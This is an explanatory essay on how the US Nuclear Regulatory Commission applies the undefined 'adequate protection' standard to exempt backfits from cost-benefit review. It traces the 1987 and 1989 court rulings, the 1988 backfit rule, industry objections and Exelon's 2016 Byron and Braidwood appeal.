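# When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may call a safety requirement "adequate protection"

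## What "adequate protection" means and what the label changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates the safety of civilian nuclear power in the United States. It issues licences, inspects plants, writes and enforces regulations, and plans for emergencies, according to an April 2026 press release (NRC, 2026). The Commission, a body of up to five voting members, sets policy, and the agency's employees, called the staff, carry it out. Licensees are the companies that hold NRC licences to build or run nuclear plants.

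The phrase "adequate protection" comes from section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, which the NRC took over in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and created the new agency. Under that section, an applicant for a reactor licence must supply the technical information the Commission needs to find that the plant will be in accord with the common defense and security and "will provide adequate protection ...". This is the main safety standard of US nuclear law, and courts have read a firm duty into it even though it appears in a sentence about the contents of an application. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, the Commission must make a positive finding of adequate protection before it licenses any reactor to operate.

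The Commission acknowledged in the Federal Register (1988) that neither the Act nor the NRC's regulations define "adequate protection" in general terms. The agency often uses "no undue risk" to mean the same thing. Adequate protection does not mean zero risk. In a 1980 case on another safety law, the Supreme Court observed that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either activity unsafe.

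The label determines whether the NRC may consider cost. If a plant needs a measure for adequate protection, the NRC must impose it regardless of cost. If the measure would only make an adequately safe plant safer, the NRC may consider the cost, and its own rules generally require it to do so for plants it has already approved. An appeals court drew this distinction in 1987, and the Act does not state it explicitly.

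### The 1987 ruling

Nuclear plants run for decades, and engineers keep learning about their weaknesses after a plant is licensed. A backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. The first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed the agency to order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection" and did not mention cost.

The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that the rule had not made the agency look systematically at the need to improve older plants. By contrast, the chairman of the NRC's own Regulatory Reform Task Force complained in 1985 that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some instances might even have made plants less safe. That year the Commission kept the requirement that a backfit substantially increase protection and added a requirement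 that the gain justify the cost.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the agency to consider cost when deciding on a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but still struck down the rule.

Judge Mikva, who wrote the opinion, found two tiers of protection in the Act. The lower tier, section 182, is compulsory. The Commission must decide what adequate protection requires and hold every plant to it, without considering cost at either stage and "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The upper tier rests on section 161, which empowers the Commission to issue rules and orders "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property". Mikva reasoned that since section 182 already requires adequate protection,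 section 161 must allow the Commission to go further. Because the Commission need not use that extra power, it may use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to use it.

The court held that cost has no place in the lower tier, but it admitted that the word "adequate" implies some discretion and that the text alone did not settle the question. It therefore relied on other evidence. Congress had explicitly required cost-benefit analysis as early as the Flood Control Act of 1936 but had not done so here. When a senator asked in 1974 whether cost ever prevented the adoption of new safety devices, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation answered that safety came first, and that if it cost additional money, it cost additional money. The agency had also refused to balance risks against benefits in a 1973 decision on the Maine Yankee plant, reasoning that a reactor is no safer because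 people need its power.

The court struck down the 1985 rule because the Commission intended to consider cost when tightening the safety standard itself. The rule exempted from its cost-benefit test any measures that a plant needed to meet the existing standard of no undue risk. But the Commission had written, and its lawyers repeated in their brief, that before tightening that standard it would ask whether the benefits justified the cost to licensees. In the court's view, this made cost part of the definition of adequate protection, which must be set without regard to cost.

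Judge Williams agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. To support the upper tier, he gave the example of an invention that makes reactors safer and costs little to build into a new plant but a great deal to add to an old one. If cost could never count, the NRC would have to require the invention in every old plant or leave it out of the new ones. On the lower tier, he thought the majority was "borrowing trouble", because the Commission was not claiming any power to weigh cost under section 182. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that closing reactors would kill more people than an expensive safety measure could save. In that case, he wrote, economic cost ought to affect what counts as adequate, and ignoring it entirely would turn the Act into a kind of "suicide pact".

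Williams conceded that such a shortage looked remote, and his objection had little practical effect because the Commission sided with the majority. The Commission said in the Federal Register that the ruling was consistent with its own policy and that it had chosen not to appeal. It reissued the backfit rule in June 1988 with the two tiers written in.

### The backfit rule, step by step

The backfitting rule is section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (a)(1) defines a backfit broadly, as a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation the licensee needs to run it. The change must result from a new regulation or from a staff position that interprets an existing regulation in a new way. It must also come after a cut-off date, which for a plant with an operating licence is ordinarily the day the NRC issued that licence.

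The second of those causes covers many cases. An inspector who reads an old regulation differently from his predecessors may cause a backfit even though nobody has written a new rule. The staff handbook in the NRC's *Management of Backfitting, Forward Fitting, Issue Finality, and Information Requests* (2019) lists inspections, reviews of licence amendments and guidance documents as places where this can happen. None of this is improper in itself. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), an NRC manual, describes backfitting as an inherent part of regulation that the agency should carry out only after a formal review.

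Paragraphs (a)(2) and (a)(3) contain the cost test. The NRC must first prepare a systematic, documented analysis. Paragraph (c) lists nine factors to consider, including the change in risk to the public from a release of radioactive material, the exposure of the plant's workers, the cost of installation and downtime, the safety effect of making the plant more complicated, and the burden on the NRC's own resources. The Commission may then require the backfit only if it finds that the measure would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A measure whose benefit exceeds its cost can therefore still fail if the benefit is trivial.

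This test is stricter than anything in the 1987 ruling, which held that the Commission *may* consider cost in the upper tier. The Commission bound itself to consider cost, and not to order the measure if the result is unfavourable. The rule therefore gives licensees a protection that the Act does not, and they have a strong interest in knowing when it applies.

Paragraph (a)(4) removes the cost test in three cases. Under the compliance exception, the staff may order whatever a plant needs to meet its licence, the NRC's existing rules and orders, or its own written commitments. The necessity exception covers action that a plant needs in order to provide adequate protection. The redefinition exception covers action that involves "defining or redefining what level of protection" the NRC should regard as adequate. It directly addresses the court's ruling by letting the Commission raise the minimum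 without applying the cost test. Only the necessity and redefinition exceptions carry the adequate-protection label. Necessity applies when a plant's standing against a fixed level has changed, and redefinition applies when the level itself has changed.

An exception lifts the cost test and also limits the Commission's discretion. Under paragraph (a)(5), the Commission "shall always require" a backfit that it finds necessary for adequate protection, so it cannot excuse the plant after making that finding.

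Under paragraph (a)(6), whoever invokes an exception must document the objectives of the change, the reasons for it and the basis for using the exception. In an emergency, this document may be written after the order is issued. It requires much less than the nine-factor analysis because it need not estimate costs or compare them with benefits. The NRC's 2019 directive adds that an evaluation for an adequate-protection backfit must include an analysis of whether there is an imminent threat.

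The Commission sets the required level of protection without regard to cost, but paragraph (a)(7) allows cost to be considered in choosing how to reach it. If two or more methods would provide adequate protection, the licensee is ordinarily free to pick the one that suits it. If the Commission has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost, provided the method achieves the objective.

The NRC's directive requires staff to ask first whether the plant needs the action for adequate protection. If it does not, they ask whether the compliance exception fits, and they turn to the cost test last. The directive also narrows the compliance exception. In 1990, according to the abstract of *Backfitting Guidelines*, costs did not count under either the compliance or the adequate protection exception. By 2019, the agency had read *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision,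 to mean that an agency must give at least some thought to cost unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Staff must therefore now consider cost when they order a compliance backfit. Adequate protection is the only ground on which the NRC may still disregard cost altogether.

That is the text as it stood in July 2026, and the NRC is rewriting much of what surrounds it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations wholesale. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal of 1 July 2026 would, among other changes, raise the threshold for the NRC to require design changes while a plant is under construction. Those amendments apply to Parts 52 and 53, which contain newer routes to a licence. The summary of 17 key provisions in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*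 (2026) includes no change to section 50.109. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### A worked example

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The staff proposes a retrofit that would cost one plant $30 million. A severe accident there would do $20 billion of damage, and the retrofit would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 30 years.

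On average the retrofit saves $20 billion × 1/100,000, or $200,000, a year. Over 30 years that comes to $6 million, a fifth of the price, so the retrofit fails the cost test. Discounting reduces the benefit further, because most of it lies years away, to about $3.9 million at 3 per cent a year and about $2.5 million at 7 per cent.

The undiscounted break-even point is where the risk reduction, multiplied by $20 billion and by 30 years, equals $30 million:

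risk reduction = $30 million ÷ ($20 billion × 30) = 5 in 100,000 a year

The retrofit would also break even with the original risk figure if the accident cost $100 billion. An error of a factor of five in either estimate would reverse the result, and nobody can measure either quantity directly. A real analysis would be less tidy, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists factors to consider but gives no formula for combining them. The staff would also have to show that the increase in protection was substantial.

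If the Commission finds that the plant needs this retrofit for adequate protection, the cost test no longer applies and the Commission must impose it, even though the equipment, price and reduction in risk are the same. The owner must spend $30 million for $6 million of expected benefit, and cannot use inability to pay as a defense. It could still save money under paragraph (a)(7). If a $12 million change to pumps and operating procedures (also invented) would reach the same level of protection, the owner could ordinarily choose that instead.

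If the retrofit had cut the risk by 6 in 100,000, the undiscounted benefit would have been $36 million. The staff could then have justified the cost without the label, as long as the gain counted as substantial, and the label would only have spared them the analysis. The label decides the outcome for measures that would fail the test, or whose benefits are too uncertain to tell whether they would pass. These are also the measures for which owners have the most reason to oppose the label and safety campaigners have the most reason to ask for it.

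When the Commission rewrote the rule, it summarized both sides' comments in the Federal Register. UCS feared that the agency would set adequate protection so low that every proposed improvement would need a cost-benefit analysis, while the industry feared a level so high that none would. UCS asked the Commission to define the term in the rule, but it declined. Under section 50.109, an exception applies when "the Commission or staff, as appropriate, finds and declares" that it does and provides a written evaluation. The rule sets no numerical threshold for this finding. In the example, the NRC must order the retrofit if it makes such a finding and may not order it otherwise.

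## The Commission's view: expert judgment, case by case

The Commission reissued the backfit rule in 1988 only to bring it into line with the 1987 ruling. But thirty utilities, citizens' groups, individuals and others sent comments, and the great majority raised questions about the phrase "adequate protection." The Commission answered them at length in the preamble, the explanation it published with the rule in the Federal Register.

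The most detailed comments came from UCS and from the Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group (NUBARG), an industry body. UCS claimed that the Commission had never ordered a backfit to achieve anything beyond adequate protection, while NUBARG claimed that it had never ordered one on the ground that compliance with the regulations was not enough. The Commission traced both claims to a worry that it would use the phrase arbitrarily, with UCS expecting too low a level of protection and the industry too high a one. Both fears could be justified, because an agency with an undefined standard could require too little in one case and too much in the next. The opposing criticisms therefore don't show that the Commission had settled on a sensible middle level.

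### Two definitions the Commission rejected

UCS asked for criteria to distinguish adequate protection from protection beyond adequate. Another commenter wanted "some real numbers" on matters such as radioactive releases and accident consequences. The Commission replied that a general definition would have to be either verbal or numerical, and that neither kind would work.

The Commission's model for a verbal definition was the "reasonable man" of the common law, the imaginary careful person against whom courts measure negligence. The Commission was willing to describe adequate protection in that style. It repeated the familiar formulas, "no undue risk" and not zero risk, and added that adequate protection has short-term and long-term aspects and that the Atomic Energy Act requires it for a plant to start operating and to keep operating. The Commission considered these statements correct,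 but thought that none of them would stop an official from misusing the phrase or give the staff much practical help.

That is persuasive up to a point, since each of these descriptions restates the standard without showing where the threshold lies. But the Commission looked for a definition that "would guard against every possible misuse", and no definition of a legal term does that. UCS had also asked for guidelines on which factors put a case inside an exception, and a list of factors could reduce disputes without eliminating them. The Commission treated the request as one for a complete definition and rejected it on that basis.

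The Commission thought that only a numerical definition would be useful, and it said that one was not yet possible. In 1986 it had adopted its safety goals, a partly numerical policy on how safe is safe enough, and the agency was still in the early stages of applying them. A numerical definition might eventually emerge from that work. The Commission did not think risk estimates were good enough to decide licensing questions on their own, let alone the question of whether to consider cost. It added, with some irritation, that several of the people now asking for numbers had previously criticized quantitative risk assessment.

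The jibe is weak, because a person can distrust a calculation and still want the official who relies on it to publish the result. The claim about the science is more serious, but the Commission was describing the methods of 1988. Its argument weakens as those methods improve, and later attempts to supply a number are a test of how much they have improved.

The NRC recently took a similar position on radiation limits. Executive Order 14300 told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, meaning doses below which exposure would count as safe. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency concluded in July that the scientific evidence does not support such limits, but that its existing dose limits are sufficient for adequate protection. So in this area the NRC accepts a numerical limit as adequate protection without treating any number as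 the point where risk disappears.

### Regulations first, then individual cases

The Commission offered expert engineering and scientific judgment, exercised mainly through regulations, rather than a definition of adequate protection. The agency identifies a hazard and then requires designs that can cope with it, with added margin and reliable backup systems. A plant that complies with the regulations is presumed to be adequately safe (the "presumption of adequacy").

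The Commission avoided saying that its regulations define adequate protection, because some of them require more than that. This distinction let it answer a citizens' group that wanted to bar the cost test from all rulemaking. The group argued that if the rules define adequate protection, then considering the cost of a new rule means considering cost in defining adequate protection, which the 1987 ruling forbids. The Commission replied that this is true only of rules that set or secure the adequate level.

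The presumption also let the Commission play down the importance of the phrase. The first question about any proposed backfit, it said, is whether the plant complies with existing requirements and the owner's written commitments. If it does not, the agency can order it to comply without deciding what is adequate. Most of the backfits the agency imposed on individual plants in the first year of the 1985 rule were of this kind. The Commission even suggested that the industry had more reason than UCS to worry about the missing definition, because UCS knew that the agency would secure compliance before it considered cost, but owners could not know how much the agency might demand beyond compliance.

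New information can rebut the presumption by revealing a hazard that nobody foresaw, or by showing that a known hazard is much more likely than engineers had thought or that margins and backups are insufficient. Engineers then have to judge how much more protection the plant needs. The Commission used UCS's own comments on the 1985 rule against it, quoting its statement that such decisions ultimately come down to the "reasoned professional judgment of the responsible official".

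Three years later the agency relied heavily on the presumption when it wrote its rule for renewing operating licences. It had to decide whether an old plant that applies for more years must meet all current safety requirements. The NRC's 1991 *Foundation for the Adequacy of the Licensing Bases* concluded that the plant need not, except where ageing raises problems unique to the renewal period. Each plant has its own "licensing basis", the set of requirements and written commitments that apply to it. These differ because the agency licensed the plants at different times and their sites and designs vary. The NRC held that all of the licensing bases still provide an acceptable level of safety, because it keeps correcting them.

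Licensees must report significant events. The staff review the reports daily and follow up on any that look like precursors to something worse. They also rank safety problems that could affect several plants as high, medium or low priority, and examine the high-priority ones further to see whether any calls adequate protection into question. The staff class those that do as "unresolved safety issues" and treat the rest as possible enhancements, which leave the plant's licensing basis unchanged.

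This is good evidence that NRC engineers can draw the line between adequate and extra protection in their ordinary work, without a definition. It also shows how much the presumption that an old plant is safe enough depends on the NRC noticing when one is not. If the reports and reviews missed a hazard, the plant would still be presumed safe until somebody found the problem.

### Restoring the level and changing the level

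Two exceptions let the agency go beyond compliance without applying the cost test. Industry commenters called them redundant and asked the Commission to delete one and limit the other to cases of significant new information. The Commission kept both because it thought each gave effect to an essential power.

Suppose, for example, that the regulations require a riverside plant to have a flood wall five metres high, which is meant to keep the yearly chance of a flood in the reactor building to 1 in 10,000. New river records then show that the yearly chance of a flood higher than five metres is 1 in 2,000. The plant still complies, but it no longer has the protection that the requirement was meant to provide. If the NRC ordered a higher wall to bring the chance back to 1 in 10,000, it would be restoring the old level of protection and would use the necessity exception.

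Now suppose that the river records have not changed and the five-metre wall performs as expected, but the Commission decides that a 1 in 10,000 chance is too high and that plants should achieve 1 in 100,000. If it orders a higher wall for that reason, it is changing the level of protection and would use the redefinition exception, even though the new wall might be the same in both cases.

The Commission accepted a limit on the necessity exception, saying that keeping it would not let the Commission "proclaim at will" that compliance is not enough. Unless the Commission redefines the level of adequate protection, overcoming the presumption of adequacy requires either significant new information or a showing that the regulations fail to address a significant safety issue. NUBARG had searched for cases in which the agency found compliance insufficient and reported none. The Commission answered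 that there had been such cases and cited a 1986 staff paper.

The Commission refused to put the same limit on the redefinition exception. The wording of this exception was awkward because it refers to "defining or redefining" adequate protection, a term the Commission had just said it could not define. In footnote 8 of the preamble, the Commission answered that these words do not necessarily require it to provide a useful and general definition, at least until one becomes possible. For the time being, it redefines adequate protection when it judges that compliance does deliver the level of protection previously thought adequate, but that this level should no longer count as adequate. It can therefore raise the minimum level of protection without having written down what the minimum was.

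The Commission gave little explanation for refusing the new-information condition. Its main concern was to keep its power to define and redefine adequate protection, which NUBARG had conceded based on the Supreme Court's 1961 decision. The Commission said that without an exception for this power, readers of the rule might think that it did not exist or that cost restricted it.

A better reason, which the Commission did not spell out, is that the standard can change without new information. The necessity exception compares a plant with a fixed standard, so a plant that used to pass can fail only if somebody has learned something about the plant, its hazards or a gap in the rules. Redefinition changes the standard itself, and a society can decide to tolerate less risk even though its engineers have discovered nothing, as in the second version of the flood example. Requiring new information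 would have made that kind of change impossible without a cost test.

The two versions of the flood example are easy to tell apart only because the invented regulation included a number. The Commission itself said that most of its regulations rest on unquantified ideas of adequate protection. Without a number, both orders would just be decisions that the plant needs a higher wall. If an owner objected that nobody had learned anything new about the river, the Commission could answer that the required level of protection had changed, and the limit on the necessity exception would then not protect the owner.

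The Commission had two answers to this. It predicted that redefinitions would be rare. It also agreed with NUBARG that it must act rationally and consistently, and that when it changes a policy it must give a reasoned analysis showing that the change is deliberate. The second answer is stronger, but it works only if the agency makes clear which exception it is using.

### The 1989 ruling

UCS sued again, and in 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Mikva, who had written the 1987 opinion, also wrote this one.

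UCS mainly argued that the rule needed objective criteria to separate improvements that are necessary for adequate protection from those that go further. Otherwise, it said, the Commission could let cost influence how it classified an improvement. UCS relied on the court's remark in its 1987 opinion that the old rule was "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness", and argued that the new rule had the same defect because its structure was much the same.

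Mikva answered that UCS had misread the earlier opinion. The 1985 rule was defective because the Commission could interpret it unlawfully, and had done so in the preamble. The 1988 rule expressly excluded that interpretation. The court had told the Commission only to track the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act does not define adequate protection, so a rule that also leaves it undefined can still follow that instruction.

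The 1985 rule did not make clear whether cost could affect the minimum level of safety. The 1988 rule does, though it leaves open how high that minimum is. In the court's view, the law required the rule to be clear only about the role of cost.

The court also approved of the case-by-case method itself. It cited *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), in which the Supreme Court held that some problems are too specialized and varied for a general rule, and that the choice between rules and individual decisions belongs mainly to the agency. It noted that the licensing regulations already supply a large body of background standards. It also pointed to UCS's concession in its reply brief that adequate protection is an evolving standard that must keep pace with new information and technology. The concession somewhat weakened the case for fixed criteria, although an evolving standard can still be written down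 at each stage.

The court also rejected UCS's other arguments. UCS complained that the rule's list of factors names many costs and few benefits, and the court pointed out that the list is open-ended. UCS attacked probabilistic risk assessment, the technique of estimating the chances and consequences of accidents, and the court replied that the rule does not require its use. UCS complained that the Commission put arbitrary dollar values on benefits such as saved lives, and the court observed that all cost-benefit analysis does this. UCS also objected that the staff manual gave the public no role in backfit decisions. The court held that it had no power to review the manual, which was internal guidance, and noted that anyone may still petition the Commission to impose a backfit.

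The decision is narrow because UCS had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the text of a rule and not any particular use of it. When UCS cited two recent decisions as examples of abuse, the court said that even if the Commission had misapplied the rule in both, this would show only that it might do so again. The court left UCS free to challenge individual applications later. The ruling therefore establishes that the Commission may proceed by expert judgment, but the court did not examine whether that judgment had been good.

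### Has a body of precedent formed?

The Commission said that it must fashion its separate judgments into a "well-reasoned and factually well-supported body of decisions", which would guide its discretion as precedent guides a common-law judge. The backfit rule centralized responsibility and required written reasons for this purpose. The comparison with common law sets a fairly demanding standard. Common-law judges publish their reasons and either follow earlier cases or explain why they differ, so an outsider who reads the cases can make a decent guess at the next result.

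In the 1990 edition of *Backfitting Guidelines*, the staff reported that since 1985 the NRC had issued a number of bulletins, generic letters and regulatory guides that counted as backfits. The agency had not applied the cost test to many of these because it considered them necessary for adequate protection or compliance. The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, made up of senior managers, examined proposals that affected more than one plant. From December 1989 the staff added a summary of their backfitting reasoning to each generic letter and bulletin. An owner who thought a measure for its plant did not qualify for an exception to the cost test could appeal within the agency.

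So decisions came with written reasons, and owners could contest them. But the same manual makes it hard to see a line of precedent on adequacy, because it reports the adequate-protection and compliance cases together, without separate counts. It also treats the necessity and redefinition exceptions as a single "adequate protection" type, though the Commission had insisted two years earlier that they were different.

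The staff kept the two adequate-protection exceptions together in the revision of *Backfitting Guidelines* that they published for comment in March 2020. In its screening procedure, a single question covers both, asking whether "one or both" apply. The rule still requires the staff to record the basis for invoking an exception, so a careful author can explain which one it is. But the question does not require the staff to choose, and a later reader who cannot tell which exception the agency used cannot work out from past decisions where the level of adequate protection now stands.

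The 2020 draft also has no chapter that collects past findings on adequate protection. Its table of contents shows about one page on how the staff should determine adequacy and about three on how they should determine compliance. The page counts are weak evidence, since experienced engineers may need little instruction, but they fit the impression that the agency has put more effort into working out what counts as compliance than what counts as adequate protection.

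Something close to binding precedent has developed on what the regulations require of a given plant, though not on how safe a plant must be. According to the draft, if the staff approve an owner's method in a safety evaluation and later decide that they were wrong, they must assess the change as a possible backfit. Their earlier interpretation holds until they justify departing from it. The draft even warns inspectors not to write that a licensee complied with a particular requirement, because that sentence would itself create a staff position. Inspectors instead write that they did not identify any findings or violations of more than minor significance.

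Meanwhile, the undefined phrase has come to matter in more decisions. In 1988 the Commission reassured commenters that compliance came first and that questions of adequacy would seldom arise. The 2019 directive, Management Directive 8.4, puts adequate protection first instead. It also brings cost into compliance backfits, which weakens the reassurance the Commission gave UCS. The phrase now matters in what the agency calls forward fitting as well, where an owner asks for an approval and the NRC grants it only if the owner meets a new requirement that the owner did not ask for. There too, adequate protection is the only justification that does not require the staff to consider cost.

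The regulations that support the presumption are also changing. In a 1 July press release (NRC, 2026), Chairman Nieh said that the proposed rewrite of the reactor rules "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Under the 1988 reasoning, the presumption applies to whatever regulations are in force, so a plant that complies with looser rules would get the same presumption as one that complied with the stricter ones. The Commission would reasonably answer that it must still ensure adequate protection and is removing only what went beyond it. The claim about what is being removed is harder to check for old rules, because before the 1987 ruling the agency had less reason to record whether a rule was needed for adequate protection or went beyond it.

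One such dispute followed the executive order, when the NRC attached conditional expiry dates to several regulations that it considered obsolete. One of them requires applicants to assess whether a reactor's core would stay cooled, or its containment intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. One objection was that adequate protection would not be maintained without the rule. In January 2026 the agency withdrew the expiry date after receiving six comments that it judged significant and adverse, but it is now going ahead with the expiry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. The objectors used the label to defend an existing requirement, whereas the commenters of 1988 were arguing about when it justifies a new one.

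## The industry's view: the label is stretched to avoid the cost test

Plant owners object to the undefined label because they have already committed their money. A company raises billions of dollars to build a reactor, relying on the NRC's approval of the design, and recovers the money over decades of selling electricity. A change that would have cost little at the design stage may require cutting into finished concrete once the plant is built. The owner cannot move its capital elsewhere, so it has little choice but to pay for the change or close the plant.

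Delay can cost more than equipment. Suppose a company has borrowed $6 billion at 7 per cent to build a plant (the figures are invented). It owes $420 million a year in interest before it sells any power, so a design change that delays the work for six months costs it $210 million in interest, in addition to the cost of parts. The cost test includes this expense, because paragraph (c) of the backfit rule lists the cost of construction delay among its nine factors. If the NRC declares that the change is needed for adequate protection, it does not have to weigh the $210 million.

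Owners see the cost test as a commitment they relied on when they invested, and the exceptions as a way the NRC could withdraw it. They object that the exceptions have no stated limit, and that the NRC decides when they apply even though the test is supposed to restrain it. They do not generally argue that a plant should be allowed to stay dangerous because repairs are expensive.

### The comments of 1987

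NUBARG, the utilities' backfitting group, made this case when the Commission proposed its revised rule in September 1987. It thought the exceptions overlapped and that the Commission had not properly explained them. According to the Federal Register, industry commenters feared that the two adequate-protection exceptions might "swallow" the rule. One objected to the idea that adequate protection could ever require more than compliance. Another worried that the Commission might redefine adequate protection in ways that threatened owners' licences.

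The commenters disagreed about the remedy. NUBARG wanted to delete the necessity exception because it thought the compliance exception already served the same purpose. Two others wanted to delete the redefinition exception as a duplicate of necessity. Whichever exception remained, the restriction they most often proposed would bar the NRC from using it without "significant new information or the occurrence of an event which clearly shows" that action was needed.

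Under that condition, an official who had come to think that an old safety margin was too thin would have had to go through the cost test. This is reasonable from an owner's point of view. Any investor in a power plant runs the risk that somebody will find a crack or an earthquake fault, but it is harder to plan for officials who change their minds about the same facts.

The Commission kept both exceptions and required new information only for the necessity exception. It forecast that redefinitions "will be rare", but nothing in the rule enforces that forecast. Still, the fear that the NRC would routinely use the exceptions to avoid the cost test was mostly conjecture at the time. NUBARG's search had turned up no case of the NRC demanding more than compliance, which made it hard to show that officials were abusing the exceptions.

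Several industry commenters also made the smaller request that the written evaluation supporting an exception cover as many of the cost test's nine factors as were appropriate. The Commission agreed that most of the factors suited an adequate-protection case. The main ones it left out were the cost of installation and downtime and the burden on the NRC's resources. But it declined to write the list into the rule, reasoning that requiring the NRC to state a backfit's objectives, reasons and basis would bring in any relevant factors.

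The refusal looks like a missed opportunity. Requiring a statement of how much each measure reduced the risk of a release, and whether it made the plant more complicated to run, would not have brought cost into the decision. It would have given owners something specific to contest and let outsiders compare findings of inadequate protection.

### What the staff ordered at Byron and Braidwood

The industry's best evidence that the NRC stretches exceptions came almost thirty years later and concerns the compliance exception. The dispute still bears on the adequate-protection label because all three exceptions let the NRC skip the same cost test, so an owner loses the same protection whichever one the staff uses.

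Exelon ran Byron and Braidwood, two power stations in Illinois with two reactors each. In these reactors, a tank called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water at high pressure. Safety valves on the tank open to release steam if the pressure gets too high. If the emergency cooling pumps start by mistake while the reactor is running, they can fill the tank with water, and the valves then discharge water instead of steam.

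In October 2015 the NRC staff concluded that nobody had shown the valves could handle water. The staff assumed that a valve not qualified for water would stick open, which would turn a fairly common fault into a leak of reactor coolant, much like a small pipe break. The plants' safety analysis report stated that faults of this moderate kind would not grow into more serious ones. The staff found that Exelon had not demonstrated this, and that the plants therefore did not comply with their licensing basis or with three of the NRC's General Design Criteria, which are broad requirements for reactor design.

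The staff had approved the same analysis in 2001 and 2004. They acknowledged that their position had changed and that the order was a backfit, but they relied on the compliance exception to avoid the cost test.

When it issued the 1985 rule, the Commission had explained that this exception was for owners who had failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A new or modified interpretation of what counts as compliance would have to go through the cost test. The dispute was therefore about whether the two earlier approvals had rested on a factual mistake.

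### The two approvals and the two appeals

Exelon's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) is partisan, but it quotes the correspondence at length. In 2000 Commonwealth Edison, which then owned the plants, was seeking permission to raise their power output. The staff wrote that they had generally not accepted a pressurizer full of water in this kind of accident, because all three safety valves might stick open. They asked the company to propose modifications.

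The company replied that it did not need any. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had asked plant owners for test evidence that such valves would open and close again with water flowing through them. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, ran the tests, and the valves closed after passing water as cold as 530°F. At Byron and Braidwood the water would be no colder than 590°F, and the company expected hotter water to do less damage. It admitted that the valves might chatter and that it could not guarantee stable operation. But it said that they would close once the pressure fell, and that even if all three leaked afterwards, the total leak would be less than the flow through one valve stuck fully open.

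The staff accepted the analysis in May 2001, finding "reasonable assurance that the valves will adequately reseat". In 2003 Exelon asked to change the valves' settings, and the staff requested a further calculation. They received it in January 2004 and accepted the analysis again that August.

The NRC's written position became stricter afterwards. In a 2005 notice to licensees and in revised guidance for reviewers in 2007, the agency stated that valves had to be qualified for water before an analysis could rely on them. In 2011, while reviewing another power increase, the staff decided that the earlier claim of qualification was unsubstantiated.

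Exelon appealed in December 2015 to William Dean, who directed the NRC's reactor office. The NRC's index of the appeal papers lists eight pages of supporting comments from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Dean rejected the appeal in May 2016. He held that the earlier approvals had been inconsistent with the agency's general position at the time, that the valves should have been qualified for water, and that Exelon had not shown they were. In his view, the staff's belief that the valves were qualified was the mistake of fact.

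In June Exelon appealed again, this time to Victor McCree, the NRC's executive director for operations. It argued first that Dean had picked the wrong standard. Both sides agreed that a moderate fault must not grow into a serious one, but they disagreed about what evidence would show that a valve could pass water and close. In 2001 the accepted evidence was the institute's tests. The staff were now relying on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure equipment. They had not asked for that in either approval, and an NRC task force had pointed out in 1979 that the code's requirements for safety valves covered only steam.

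Exelon also argued that the earlier staff had made no factual mistake. They had known about the tests, asked questions about them and accepted the answers. At a public meeting in March 2016, a member of Dean's appeal panel had agreed that the 2005 notice did not show an omission or mistake in the earlier approvals. If a later official's disagreement could count as a mistake of fact, Exelon wrote, an owner could never rely on an approval, however explicit and thorough.

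McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, eleven months after the original order. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) described the result as a defeat for the staff's attempt to use the compliance exception, which would have spared them a cost-benefit justification. The agency had taken the second appeal seriously. The index to the NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) lists a 61-page report from a new review panel and a 48-page assessment of core damage frequency (the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged), an estimate the compliance exception does not require.

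Judging by the correspondence Exelon quotes, the company had the stronger argument about the exception, because the NRC staff knew in 2001 what they were approving. That does not settle whether the valves are good enough. The staff had been reluctant to accept a pressurizer full of water even before the approvals, and Exelon had conceded that the valves might not work smoothly. A careful engineer could conclude that the NRC had accepted too little evidence. Under the Commission's 1985 explanation, though, that engineer would have to show that the change is worth its cost.

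### From compliance to adequate protection

The Byron and Braidwood order shows how officials could stretch the "adequate protection" label. It does not prove that the NRC does so, because the staff did not base the order on a finding that the four reactors lacked adequate protection. Dean described the standard in very general terms, as a principle that moderate faults must not become serious ones. That principle already bound every plant of this kind, so officials could present almost any new view of what satisfies it as existing law that the owner had broken. They could do the same with "adequate protection," which is even more general.

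Exelon could win because the Commission had written down what the compliance exception was for, and the staff's letters showed what the staff had known in 2001 and 2004. An owner accused of falling below adequate protection could challenge the engineering, but it would have no written level of protection to compare its plant against.

The agency has since tightened the compliance exception by requiring staff to consider cost when they use it. It based that change on *Michigan v. EPA*, so Exelon does not deserve all the credit. The 2020 draft guidelines also protect approvals like Exelon's two if the agency later changes its mind.

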